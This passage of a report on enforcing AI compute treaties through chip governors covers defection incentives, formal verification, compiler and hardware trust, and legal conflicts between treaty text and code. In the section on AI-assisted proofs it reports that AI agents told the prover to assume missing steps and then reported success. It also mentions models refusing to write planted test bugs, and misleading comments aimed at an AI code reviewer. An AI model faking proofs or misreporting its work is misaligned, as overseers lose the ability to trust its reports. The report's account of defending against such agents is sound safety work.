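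The release would depend on the date, which creates another opportunity for abuse. If the governors got the time only from signed messages, the other states could block the release of a departing member's chips by not sending any. An internal clock avoids this, but the owner might try to make it run fast.

### When does it pay to break the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement. Continued cooperation has a value of 1. If one side secretly breaks the rules, the other eventually finds out and both start racing. Winning the race has a value of $W$, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Let $p$ be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and $q$ the chance that the first side to defect wins if it does not. Cooperation holds if

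$$W(1-p)\,q < 1$$

With $W = 1.5$ and $p = 0.1$, a state gains by defecting only if $q$ is above $1/1.35$, or 0.74, which is odds of almost three to one. Aarne and Petrie base the 10% figure for $p$ partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They chose a figure above 5% because an uncontrolled race should be riskier and because smaller catastrophes count too.

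The result is sensitive to the value of winning, $W$. If $W$ is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, so a small head start would make defection worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic. If losing the race has a value of 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.68.

A catastrophe could also be much worse than losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this in a separate model of a ban on superintelligence. They find that if states consider a loss of control harmful enough, pausing serves their own interests. If they consider it less harmful and are almost level, they both race. Setting the value of catastrophe at −1 in Aarne and Petrie's model, with defeat still at 0, raises the threshold from 0.74 to 0.81.

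Chip-enforced rules can make defection more attractive by raising $q$, the defector's chance of winning. A state that discovers cheating can start racing the same day under a certification policy, but under a blocking policy its chips remain limited until it gets a release or bypasses the governors itself. If this delay raises $q$ from 0.6 to 0.8, the value of defecting rises from 0.81 to 1.08, and cooperation no longer holds. A software flaw would be worse than physical tampering, because a state could free many chips at once instead of opening them one by one.

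Certification has a different weakness. Each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, so a collapse could lead to a sudden and very dangerous race. In the model, that danger also discourages defection, and a 30% chance of catastrophe would raise the threshold to 0.95. Aarne and Petrie conclude that certification would probably be more stable, as long as it really addresses the risks. The main exception would be if a few hours without limits could give one side a decisive advantage, which they don't currently consider very plausible.

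The model also treats $q$ as constant, although $q$ may rise during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop developing more capable AI while their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six. Because the leader has less time to respond, both countries have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months.

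These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest how much a slow release could matter. Any delay before the leader can respond uses up part of the catch-up time. If the leader needed three months to free its chips, the catch-up time would have to be at least 9.9 months instead of 6.9, and cooperation would break down well before month 18.9.

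## How can states check that the policy code hides nothing?

Before a state signs a policy, it needs to know that the code does only what the treaty allows. Another state might have added hidden code that exempts its own chips, stops other countries' chips, or leaks their secrets. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include a governor with no backdoor for surveillance or control, and no deliberate flaw that lets insiders get around the rules. Davidad adds that owners should be able to rely on their data staying private regardless of later firmware updates.

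Publishing the source code helps, but the unwanted function may be somewhere else.

| Where it could sit | What it could do | Main check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule source | Exempt or block one country's jobs | Review and mathematical proof | A rule that differs from the treaty |
| Compiler | Add a function that isn't in the source | Compiling with a second, unrelated compiler | The same trick in both compilers |
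| Installed binary | Differ from the version the states reviewed | Reproducible builds and attestation | Hardware that reports a false hash |
| Governor hardware | Override correct code | Processors from rival blocs, imaging and sampling | Small batches and very subtle changes |
| Confidential test data | Fail one developer's models unfairly | Limits on what the data can affect, and later publication | Bias that nobody notices until publication |

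### What does formal verification prove?

Suppose somebody adds a line to the policy that refuses any job whose 64-bit label has one particular value. A tester who tried a billion labels a second would need up to 585 years to find that value. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input. A program called a proof checker then confirms each step of the proof.

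Consider a policy with a single rule:

```
check(total, limit):
    if total > limit:  return REFUSED
    return PERMITTED
```

Let $w$ be a workload together with everything the governor has on record about it, $G(w)$ the verdict, and $R$ the set of published rules. Owners want a guarantee that the governor never refuses a job without a published reason:

$$\forall w:\quad G(w) = \text{REFUSED} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, r \in R : \; w \text{ violates } r$$

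The program returns `REFUSED` in only one place, which it reaches only if the total is above the limit. Exceeding the limit is the published violation, so the property holds for all workloads. The hidden line would add a second path to `REFUSED`, and the proof would fail because a job with the secret label could be refused with a total of zero.

The other states also need the reverse guarantee, that nobody has a hidden exemption:

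$$\forall w:\quad \big(\exists\, r \in R : \; w \text{ violates } r\big) \;\Rightarrow\; G(w) \ne \text{PERMITTED}$$

Trying to prove this can also expose accidental errors. If a programmer stores the total FLOP count in a 64-bit integer, a count too large for it wraps round to a small number, and the governor permits a run far above the limit. A proof that models 64-bit arithmetic would fail at that point.

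Owners will also want to know that the governor reveals nothing except its verdict. Let $P(w)$ be the facts that are public anyway, such as a model's hash, and $O(w)$ everything the governor sends out. The requirement is

$$P(w_1) = P(w_2) \;\text{ and }\; G(w_1) = G(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; O(w_1) = O(w_2)$$

Two jobs with the same public facts and the same verdict must produce identical output, whatever secrets they contain. A monitor can't enforce this by watching one run, but a proof can establish it because the proof covers every pair of runs. The flexHEG design makes the property easier to prove, since the governor could output just a signed certificate. The owner would decide whether to show the certificate to anyone.

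Even a yes-or-no verdict reveals some information. An attacker who could load a new question every ten minutes and get a verdict each time would learn 144 bits a day. At that rate, copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about 21 million years, but copying a 256-bit secret key would take less than two days. The states should therefore also prove that no policy can read the governor's keys.

All these proofs are easier in a small policy language than in general firmware. They don't show whether the published rules are reasonable. If one rule is "refuse any job on the signed blocklist", the governor satisfies the first property no matter how unfair the blocklist is.

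### What is the evidence from real systems?

The best-known verified system is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, it had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. At that rate, verifying a policy of 500 lines would take just over one person-year. The firmware beneath the policy is much larger. flexHEG's designers recommend Caliptra, an open-source security processor, as a possible basis for the governor, and MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, count 37,000 lines in its core firmware. Verifying that much code at seL4's rate would take about 85 person-years.

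The seL4 researchers later proved that a compiled version of the kernel matches its source, and that the kernel can stop information from flowing between programs it keeps apart. Both results matter for a treaty, but the second doesn't cover leaks through timing.

Davidad cites HACMS, a programme that the American military research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s, as a demonstration that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. In its best-known trial, hired attackers who already controlled a less critical part of an unmanned helicopter's computer couldn't reach the flight controls, which seL4 kept separate. The trial is good evidence that the separation worked, but weaker evidence for Davidad's general claim, because a failed attack can't show that no attack exists. Davidad also excludes physical attacks and supply-chain tampering, which a treaty has to consider.

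The access-control language Cedar is closer to a policy engine for chips. Its developers wrote a model of it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved properties of that model. They then ran the model and the production code on many random inputs and compared the results. According to *How We Built Cedar*, the proofs exposed four bugs and the testing exposed another 21.

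This works well against accidents but is less reassuring against sabotage. The proof covers the model, while customers run the production code, and random tests would almost certainly miss a trigger as rare as the 64-bit label. In a treaty system, the governor should run the code that the proof covers, even if it is slower.

### Where does verified software still fail?

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They found 16, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

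For example, one server treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole message, so a partial message could crash it. Another bug let a client insert extra commands into a request. A governor would have a similar layer, which reads the chip's counters, interprets signed messages and passes on the verdict. In the three systems, the bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines of such code, so auditors should probably spend more time there than on the proved rules. But the systems were research prototypes, so their bug count isn't a good guide to a mature product's.

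The last step, in which the program reports its result, is easy to overlook. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build a verified program that checks other programs' proofs. In an early design, someone could swap the commands that report success and failure. The altered program still passed verification, but it printed "verified" every time it rejected something. A governor with the same gap could make the correct decision but send the chip the opposite one.

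Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short, false proof of the theorem that Lean accepted. The proof exploited a text-handling function that, for certain extreme inputs, gave one result according to its mathematical definition and another when compiled. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions did include an extra entry showing that the proof relied on the compiler, so a careful auditor would have noticed.

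Some flaws are worse because they are in the kernel, the part of Lean that makes the final check. Lean's September release notes (Lean, 2026) list three ways to get a false statement accepted, all found by OpenAI's internal AI models and since fixed. They require a deliberately constructed input, so they would matter far more to a state checking a rival's proof than to developers checking their own work.

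A second, independent checker helps, but Lean (2026) warned in July that one crafted proof could get past two checkers at once by exploiting an unrelated bug in each. States could keep every proof and check it again whenever the checkers improve. That might expose a forged proof years later, though the chips would have been running the policy in the meantime.

A valid proof of the wrong specification is harder to catch. In another project, described in *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised AI agents that wrote and verified security software. One program passed every proof even though an agent had swapped two fields in the formula for a secret key. Nobody had specified the correct order as a property to prove. The error appeared only when the program failed to exchange encrypted data with an independent program.

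A proof also cannot show that a specification matches the treaty. Rival states would need the equivalent of Philipp's test to check this. They would write policies independently and then compare the policies' verdicts.

### Does the chip run the code that the states reviewed?

The signing states can compare hashes to check that they have all compiled the same policy, but only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible because the compiler includes the current time, a folder name or the order in which it read the files. Developers have to set these details to constant values or remove them. In Philipp's zero-trust project, a separate AI agent similarly rebuilds each program from a clean start and compares the two files bit for bit.

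Once the policy is installed, an owner can compare the hash in the governor's attestation with that of a home-built file.

If all the states use the same compiler, though, their files could match even if the compiler has added something hidden. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described this danger in a 1984 lecture. A malicious compiler could detect when it was compiling a particular program, such as the one that checks passwords, and add a backdoor. It could also detect its own source code and insert the same behaviour into every new version of itself. Its author could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source of the compiler or the password program, but every future build would still contain the backdoor.

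David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling method, published in 2005, can detect this. Suppose a state suspects a compiler binary $X$, supposedly produced when the compiler compiled its own public source code.

1. The state compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, $T$. The result, $Y_1$, should behave as the source specifies, although its bytes will differ from those of $X$.
2. It uses $Y_1$ to compile the same source again, which gives $Y_2$.
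3. It compares $Y_2$ with $X$. If $X$ is honest, both files are the output of equivalent compilers working on the same source, so they should be identical.

If $X$ contains Thompson's trick, the files will differ unless $T$ contains the same trick. $T$ can be old or slow, since the state needs it only for this test. Each state could therefore choose a compiler it trusts, without persuading anyone else to trust it. A mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, because the build may not be reproducible. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to review that source, which is millions of lines long for a major compiler.

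A verified compiler reduces that work. The C compiler CompCert has a proof that it translates programs correctly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that this proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. But another compiler has to turn CompCert itself into machine code, and that compiler could have the problem Thompson described. For a short policy, it may be simplest to prove that the finished machine code matches the source, as was done for seL4, so that nobody needs to trust the compiler.

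### Can a completely public design hide a weakness?

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for cryptography, is the usual precedent. NIST published it in 2006 with two fixed constants. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the constants might hold a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. Nobody else could tell from the published standard whether that number existed. Leaked documents in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the National Security Agency (NSA) had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Aarne and Petrie describe the NSA's role as speculation.

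A proof or a reproducible build would not have helped, because even correct code would have implemented the weak standard. The problem was a choice that nobody had explained, so Aarne and Petrie want rival states to design the system together and justify each decision in detail. When a design needs an arbitrary constant, the states could derive it by a public procedure, such as taking digits of pi, so that nobody can pick a convenient value.

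Unexplained choices cause suspicion even if they are harmless. Aarne and Petrie also mention DES, an encryption standard from the 1970s whose internal tables the NSA helped to choose. For years, critics suspected that the tables hid a backdoor. The tables turned out to strengthen DES against an attack that was still secret when the standard came out, although DES's short key was a real weakness.

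A policy that uses a neural network to recognise disguised training would contain millions of unexplained constants. Its developers could publish the training data, the code and the random seed, so other states could retrain the network and check that they get the same constants. That would rule out someone changing the constants after training, but not misleading examples in the original data. The remaining risk is a good reason to let such a classifier flag jobs for human inspection but not block them.

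### How can states check the hardware?

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and to claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. There is no known public evidence of either, but Nvidia couldn't prove this because outsiders can't inspect its full designs. States would have better grounds to suspect a treaty governor, since its purpose is to restrict the chip.

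If the governor is open source, inspectors can compare chips with the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips to see whether they match. They also suggest building some or all of the governor from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure may make irregularities easier to find. The owner can also load any of several equivalent configurations, which makes it difficult for a dishonest manufacturer to predict where on the chip a particular function will be.

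#### Processors from rival blocs

If two blocs can't agree on one trustworthy governor, each could supply its own. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the two governors follow the same specification, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A hidden exemption in one governor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Countries outside the blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie expect the extra cost to be tolerable, for instance if it raised the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

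The device still needs a mechanism to compare the outputs, and both sides have to trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They reject the simpler option of each bloc building the governors for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let the builder restrict those chips.

Requiring two processors to agree makes sabotage easier, because either bloc could secretly design its own processors to disagree on a chosen date and stop every chip. Petrie and Aarne propose using three processors and a majority vote, so that one faulty processor can't stop the chip. But if there are only two blocs, one of them might make two of the three processors and control every vote. To prevent this, the third processor would have to come from a manufacturer that both blocs trust, and that processor might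 then be enough on its own.

Certificates need particular care because many signature methods use random numbers, which a compromised processor could choose to encode a hidden message. If both processors hold the same key and use a method without randomness, they will produce identical signatures when working correctly, so comparing the signatures would reveal any attempt to smuggle out data this way.

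#### Scanning and sampling

Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, with detailed imaging of at least some of them. Suppose somebody has altered $n$ chips, and inspectors test each chip with probability $p$. The chance that they test at least one altered chip is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For 1,000 altered chips and a testing rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives a 63% chance of detecting at least one. A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mislabels the formula as the chance of testing none, but their 63% is correct. This figure assumes that the tests always recognise an altered chip. The table also shows the chance if the tests miss half of the altered chips they check.

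| Altered chips | Testing 1 in 1,000 | Testing 1 in 1,000, but missing half | Testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | Almost 100% |

Sampling therefore protects a lenient treaty much better than a strict one. A state would need about 100,000 altered H100s to break a ban at 10^27 FLOP within 120 days, and inspectors would almost certainly test one of them. It would need only about 100 to break the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24, and inspectors who tested 1 in 1,000 chips would have a 10% chance of catching the state. Aarne and Petrie add that stealing a model may take just one compromised device.

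Testing more chips is expensive because detailed imaging usually means removing a chip's layers one by one, which destroys it. Inspectors could save money by testing governor chips before anyone attaches them to costly AI chips, but they would then miss any tampering during assembly. Imaging also may not reveal every change to a chip. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer can weaken a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing the visible layout. Researchers later detected some of these changes with an electron microscope.

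To make tampering less useful, Aarne and Petrie would give each customer a random selection of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch. If a million chips included 1,000 altered ones, a buyer of 10,000 would receive about ten. Aarne and Petrie also want representatives of each bloc in the factories, and an organisation other than the manufacturer to test every governor.

A 63% chance of detection would be poor protection if one successful act of tampering were catastrophic, but it may be enough to deter a state that fears exposure. Ansari supports this standard, arguing that a treaty should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than expect unbreakable hardware. However, Ansari cites an auditing framework that puts destructive testing of hardware samples in its highest level of assurance. Its developers considered that level not yet technically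 or organisationally feasible.

### What if part of the policy has to stay secret?

Davidad would let otherwise public policies include confidential data for evaluating models. Secret test questions are harder for developers to train for, but their author could include some that only a rival's models are likely to fail, or use the test to learn something about those models.

The states could keep the program public and prove that the secret data can affect only a score. A malicious question might then produce an unfair result, but it couldn't unlock an exemption or switch off a chip. Each bloc could write half the questions, and the governor could score each half separately. If a model did well on one half and badly on the other, human reviewers would investigate before anyone blocked it.

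The states could also record the hash of each test when they approve it and publish the questions after the test expires. Developers could then check that the governor used those questions and complain if they were biased. This would discourage abuse, but the complaint would come too late for a developer who had lost months of work. Secret tests therefore suit a certification policy better than a blocking one.

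### How has AI changed the cost of finding flaws and writing proofs?

AI systems can now search security firmware for bugs cheaply. MacDonald and colleagues ran AI agents on Caliptra and two other open-source projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, although some were duplicates from separate runs. Each scan cost between about $8 and $180. Three projects also use the system to check proposed changes before accepting them, and signing states could check every policy update the same way.

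Code can still contain bugs when a scan finds none. The best run found 17 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware. The largest group was 22 bugs that maintainers had fixed without issuing a formal warning. One model found 12 of these, and another found 6 of the same 12. Finding the ten that both missed mostly required comparing the code with an outside standard or following the state of the hardware through a restart. Repeating the scan with more models may therefore miss the same bugs.

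The experiment measured accidental bugs, and deliberate ones could be harder to find. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the AI reviewer, such as misleading instructions in its comments, but rival states couldn't assume that. The researchers would also like to test their system on realistic planted bugs, but in early trials the models often refused to write them. When two human experts judged the same finding, they agreed only 51% of the time on whether it was a security bug, so a state accused of planting a weakness could probably find reputable experts to defend it.

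Attackers can run the same scans and need only one usable flaw, but defenders can search first. Flaws in a chip's permanent start-up code last as long as the chip, so the states should publish that code and scan it for a long time before manufacturing any chips. A state that found a flaw might keep it secret, but this is riskier if its rivals can find the same flaw for a few hundred dollars.

Fixing flaws may become harder to keep up with than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used an AI model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic had withheld the details others would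 need to judge its claims. Patching would be even slower under a treaty that requires several governments to review and sign each repair.

Proofs are also getting faster to write. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp compares six weeks of work by a junior developer on one encryption program with about six hours spent supervising AI agents on a comparable one. That is a 40-fold reduction in labor, or about 20-fold with review and preparation included. If the same reduction applied to a proof like seL4's, the 85 person-years for Caliptra's firmware would fall to between two and four. That is optimistic, because the reduction comes from a single comparison and most of Philipp's proofs show only that a program won't crash or misuse memory, which is much easier than proving that it does the right thing.

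When an agent couldn't complete a proof, it sometimes told the prover to assume the missing steps and then reported success. Philipp's zero-trust project therefore treats the agents as potential adversaries. People review the specifications, software stops the agents from changing them, and two separately written checkers examine most kinds of proof. In tests with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools protecting the process let some through in six places, which Philipp then fixed. The project also found flaws in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, the programs that search for proofs automatically.

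This arrangement would suit rival states because they wouldn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. Proofs can also reveal bugs that scans miss. Category Labs, which verifies parts of its own blockchain software, reports finding bugs that the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

Scans can test the parts that proofs leave out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an AI-assisted test of a verified data-compression program. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors. The test found two bugs outside the proof, one of them in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The states could use proofs for a governor's rules and focus most of their scanning on the counters, message handling and start-up code around them.

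## Which governs when the treaty text and the chip code diverge?

Even after audits and proofs, a policy may differ from the treaty it encodes. Suppose a treaty copies the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, which applies to the raw or the weighted count of operations, whichever is higher. The treaty's annex gives FP32 operations a weight of 2 and FP8 operations a weight of one half. A programmer accidentally swaps the two weights, and five signing states approve the policy without noticing.

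Companies in states A and B then each plan a run of 6 × 10^23 operations.

| Run | Total under the treaty | Total under the code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's company, in FP32 | 1.2 × 10^24, above the limit | 6 × 10^23 | Permitted |
| B's company, in FP8 | 6 × 10^23, below the limit | 1.2 × 10^24 | Refused |

If a bug in the chip code permits a run by party A that the treaty text forbids, and also blocks a run by party B that the text allows, then A has a reason to defend the code and B has a reason to defend the text.

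### Bugs, disputed readings and cases nobody foresaw

The swapped weights are plainly a bug, because anyone who compares the code with the annex can see what the programmer meant to write. A disagreement over what the treaty means is harder to settle. Code that adds up successive post-training runs would refuse a second run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on an old model, although the MIRI draft's literal wording allows it. The model's owner would call the refusal an error, while another state might say it applies the treaty correctly.

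Sometimes the negotiators never considered the case. An analogue processor, for instance, can multiply numbers by combining beams of light, without performing separate floating-point operations. A governor that counts FLOP would record no FLOP and permit a run of any size. The treaty text would not clearly forbid the run either, even if it produced the kind of model that the states meant to ban.

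A "permitted" verdict makes a run lawful only if the treaty gives it that effect. Article 26 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, so A would break the treaty by knowingly letting the FP32 run finish. B is within its legal rights but can't use its chips. It may also have nobody to hold responsible, since all five states signed the faulty policy in good faith. A treaty with a blocking policy should therefore specify who pays for wrongful refusals.

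### How would lawyers interpret the text?

China is a party to the Vienna Convention, while the United States signed but never ratified it. But the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, says in its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) that the rules on interpretation in Articles 31 and 32 also apply as customary international law.

Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, and any later practice that shows such an agreement. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use the negotiating record to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

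These rules easily settle the case of the swapped weights, because the annex gives the correct numbers. For successive training runs, the literal wording favours the owner, but the treaty's purpose favours adding the runs together. The case of the analogue processor depends on whether the meaning of "FLOP" can change over time. In 2009 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) read the word "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua to include carrying tourists. "FLOP" is a much narrower term, so the same argument might fail, in which case the states would have to amend the treaty.

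### Could the code be part of the treaty?

Many treaties have authentic texts in several languages. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, these texts are equally authoritative unless the parties give one priority. Interpreters presume that the texts mean the same thing. If a difference remains, they choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose. States could try to use this rule by declaring the policy's source code another authentic text.

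This works for ordinary languages because words are flexible. An 1890 boundary treaty between Britain and Germany used "centre of the main channel" in English and "Thalweg" in German, and the ICJ treated the two as having the same meaning. A weight of 2 is harder to reconcile with a weight of one half. The interpreter would have to choose one, and would probably look to the words to find the treaty's purpose. Few of the diplomats who authenticated the code would have been able to read it.

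The code could instead be an annex to the treaty. An annex can be fully binding, but then every bug fix would change the treaty, so the states would need a quick way to amend the annex, like the procedures for adjusting thresholds.

If the treaty doesn't give the code any status, the code is at most evidence of what the parties agreed. An initial policy that all the parties accepted when they concluded the treaty would be part of the context under Article 31. A prototype from the negotiations would be part of the record that interpreters may consult under Article 32. In the guide to its 2024 model law on automated contracting, UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade law commission, notes that code can contain the terms of a contract but often only carries out terms set elsewhere. A chip policy looks more like the second case.

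A treaty could also give the code authority over a single term. Article 31 allows the parties to give a word a special meaning, so they could define a run's FLOP as the number a named reference program returns. This suits arithmetic, which is often clearer in code than in prose. But it would have made the swapped weights legally binding, so the agreed test cases should take priority over the program.

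Boundary maps are the closest precedent, because they also turn a treaty's words into something people can apply. France and Siam agreed in 1904 that part of their border would follow a watershed. A later French map placed the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side, and Siam, now Thailand, did not object for decades. In 1962 the ICJ accepted the line on the map. The International Law Commission points out that the court left open whether the map departed from the watershed, though many people assume it did. In a 1988 arbitration over Taba, on the border between Egypt and Israel, the tribunal remarked that the boundary marked on the ground would prevail over the written agreement if the two conflicted.

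These decisions give only limited support for letting the code govern. Courts have a special interest in keeping borders stable, whereas a chip policy may change every three months. Thailand also stayed silent for decades, while B would complain as soon as its chips refused a lawful run.

### Can the states simply correct the error?

Article 79 of the Vienna Convention sets out how to correct mistakes in a treaty's text. The depositary, which is the state or organisation that keeps the original, proposes a correction and makes it if nobody objects by a set deadline. If a state objects, the depositary only passes the objection on to the other states. A state that benefits from a bug in the chip code could therefore keep blocking its correction.

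This procedure would apply to the swapped weights only if the code were part of the treaty text. Otherwise the text contains no error, and the states only need to sign a new policy. That may be no easier, because A might also be able to veto it.

A correction under Article 79 normally applies as if the error had never existed. If the code were an authentic text, correcting it would make A's run illegal retroactively, even if the company had relied on the verdict in good faith. The states can decide otherwise. For example, they could agree not to punish the company but require it to keep the model encrypted until they decide whether anyone may use it.

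### Three possible precedence clauses

The treaty could avoid some of these arguments with a clause that specifies whether the text or the code governs. The table shows how three versions of that clause would apply to the swapped weights.

| Clause | A's FP32 run, which the chips permit | B's FP8 run, which the chips refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The text prevails | Illegal from the start | Legal, but blocked until the states sign a fix |
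| The code prevails | Legal until the states change the code | Illegal until the states change the code |
| The code is presumed correct until a panel rules otherwise | Legal until the ruling, then A must stop it | Blocked until the ruling, then the panel releases it |

If the text prevails, both companies get the correct legal result, but B's chips still won't run the job. A can also benefit by delaying the fix. A clause that gives the text priority suits a certification policy better, because the company in B could run the job anyway and explain the missing certificate.

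If the code prevails, every chip owner can find out what is legal by testing the policy, but anyone who finds a bug benefits from keeping it secret. A state that had planted the bug could claim that the other states had agreed to it, because the policy, once signed, would override the negotiated text.

A presumption in favour of the code lets owners rely on it while still allowing correction. Its value depends on how quickly the panel acts. At an H100's rated FP32 speed, A's run would take 104 days on 1,000 chips but only 25 hours on 100,000. A panel with a two-week deadline would stop the slower run in time but not the faster one. The treaty could pause very large runs as soon as a signing state complained, but a rival could then use complaints to delay them. Limiting how many pauses each state can trigger would reduce this abuse.

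The panel must also be able to rule against a powerful state. If each major power could veto the panel's rulings, A could protect its run indefinitely. The Vienna Convention has a useful method for appointing conciliators. Each side chooses two, and those four choose a chair. If any appointment isn't made in time, the UN Secretary-General makes it.

The rest of that procedure would be far too slow. It covers most disputes about whether a treaty is invalid or has ended, but not ordinary disputes about its meaning. The parties have 12 months from the first objection to find a solution. Appointing the conciliators can take another four months, and their report up to 12 more. The whole process can take about 28 months and produces only a recommendation. An AI treaty would need short deadlines and binding rulings.

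The presumption seems the best of the three clauses for a blocking policy, provided it doesn't protect an owner or state that knew about the bug. That exception would remove much of the incentive to keep a bug secret, although it can be hard to prove what someone knew.

### What happened when contracts became code?

Contracts carried out by software have already caused similar disputes. The best-known involved The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Under its terms, the code took priority over any description in words. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a function that paid out money before it updated the account's balance, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. In a letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the code allowed this.

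No court ruled on that argument. In July most Ethereum users adopted a software change that returned the money. A minority refused and continued with the original record, now called Ethereum Classic. So people who had agreed that the code would prevail abandoned that rule within weeks of a costly bug. States would probably do the same if a bug threatened their security, so a clause under which the code always prevails may not be credible.

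In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, left its market with few orders. B2C2's trading program then sold ether at about 250 times the usual price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held by four to one in *Quoine v B2C2* that Quoine had broken the contract.

Quoine had argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, because a program has no knowledge. The programmer had included the extreme price as a precaution and had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Under the majority's approach, A could keep a benefit from the swapped weights unless somebody could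 prove what its officials or programmers had known. Mance's approach would be easier to apply to rival states, because it depends less on access to their internal records.

UNCITRAL's model law includes an optional rule for cases where an automated system does something its user couldn't reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on the action if it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A treaty could adopt a similar rule for verdicts, so that A could not rely on a permission it knew the other states had given by accident.

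The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts* (2021) recommends that courts in England and Wales interpret source code by asking what a "reasonable coder" would think it told the computer to do. In its example, a program should transfer ten ether from Bob to Alice every week, but an upgrade to the programming language makes it transfer only five in the third week. If the contract meant whatever the program did, Alice would have no claim. Under the Commission's test, she can argue that the code meant ten ether.

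For a treaty, this test would help if a compiler or hardware fault changed what the source code does. It would help less with the swapped weights, because that mistake is in the source code itself, and a reasonable coder would notice it only by also considering the annex. SCL's *Law Commission concludes that the laws of England and Wales can accommodate smart legal contracts* reports that the Commission wants courts to consider context, but also encourages parties to specify how their written and coded terms relate.

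The comparison with contracts is limited because companies have to obey courts. The ICJ can decide a case between states only with their consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general compulsory jurisdiction. Quoine could also pay damages for the trades it had reversed, whereas money can't undo the training of a dangerous model. Commercial parties often use software that somebody else wrote, but the states in a treaty approve the code themselves, and one of them may have planted the bug.

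### Can signing an update amend the treaty?

An update that changes a number within an agreed range uses a power the treaty already grants. But an update that redefines which computations count as training changes what the states have to do, even if nobody edits the treaty text. Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment requires agreement between the parties, so it matters whether their cryptographic signatures on the update express that agreement.

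#### Who can bind a state?

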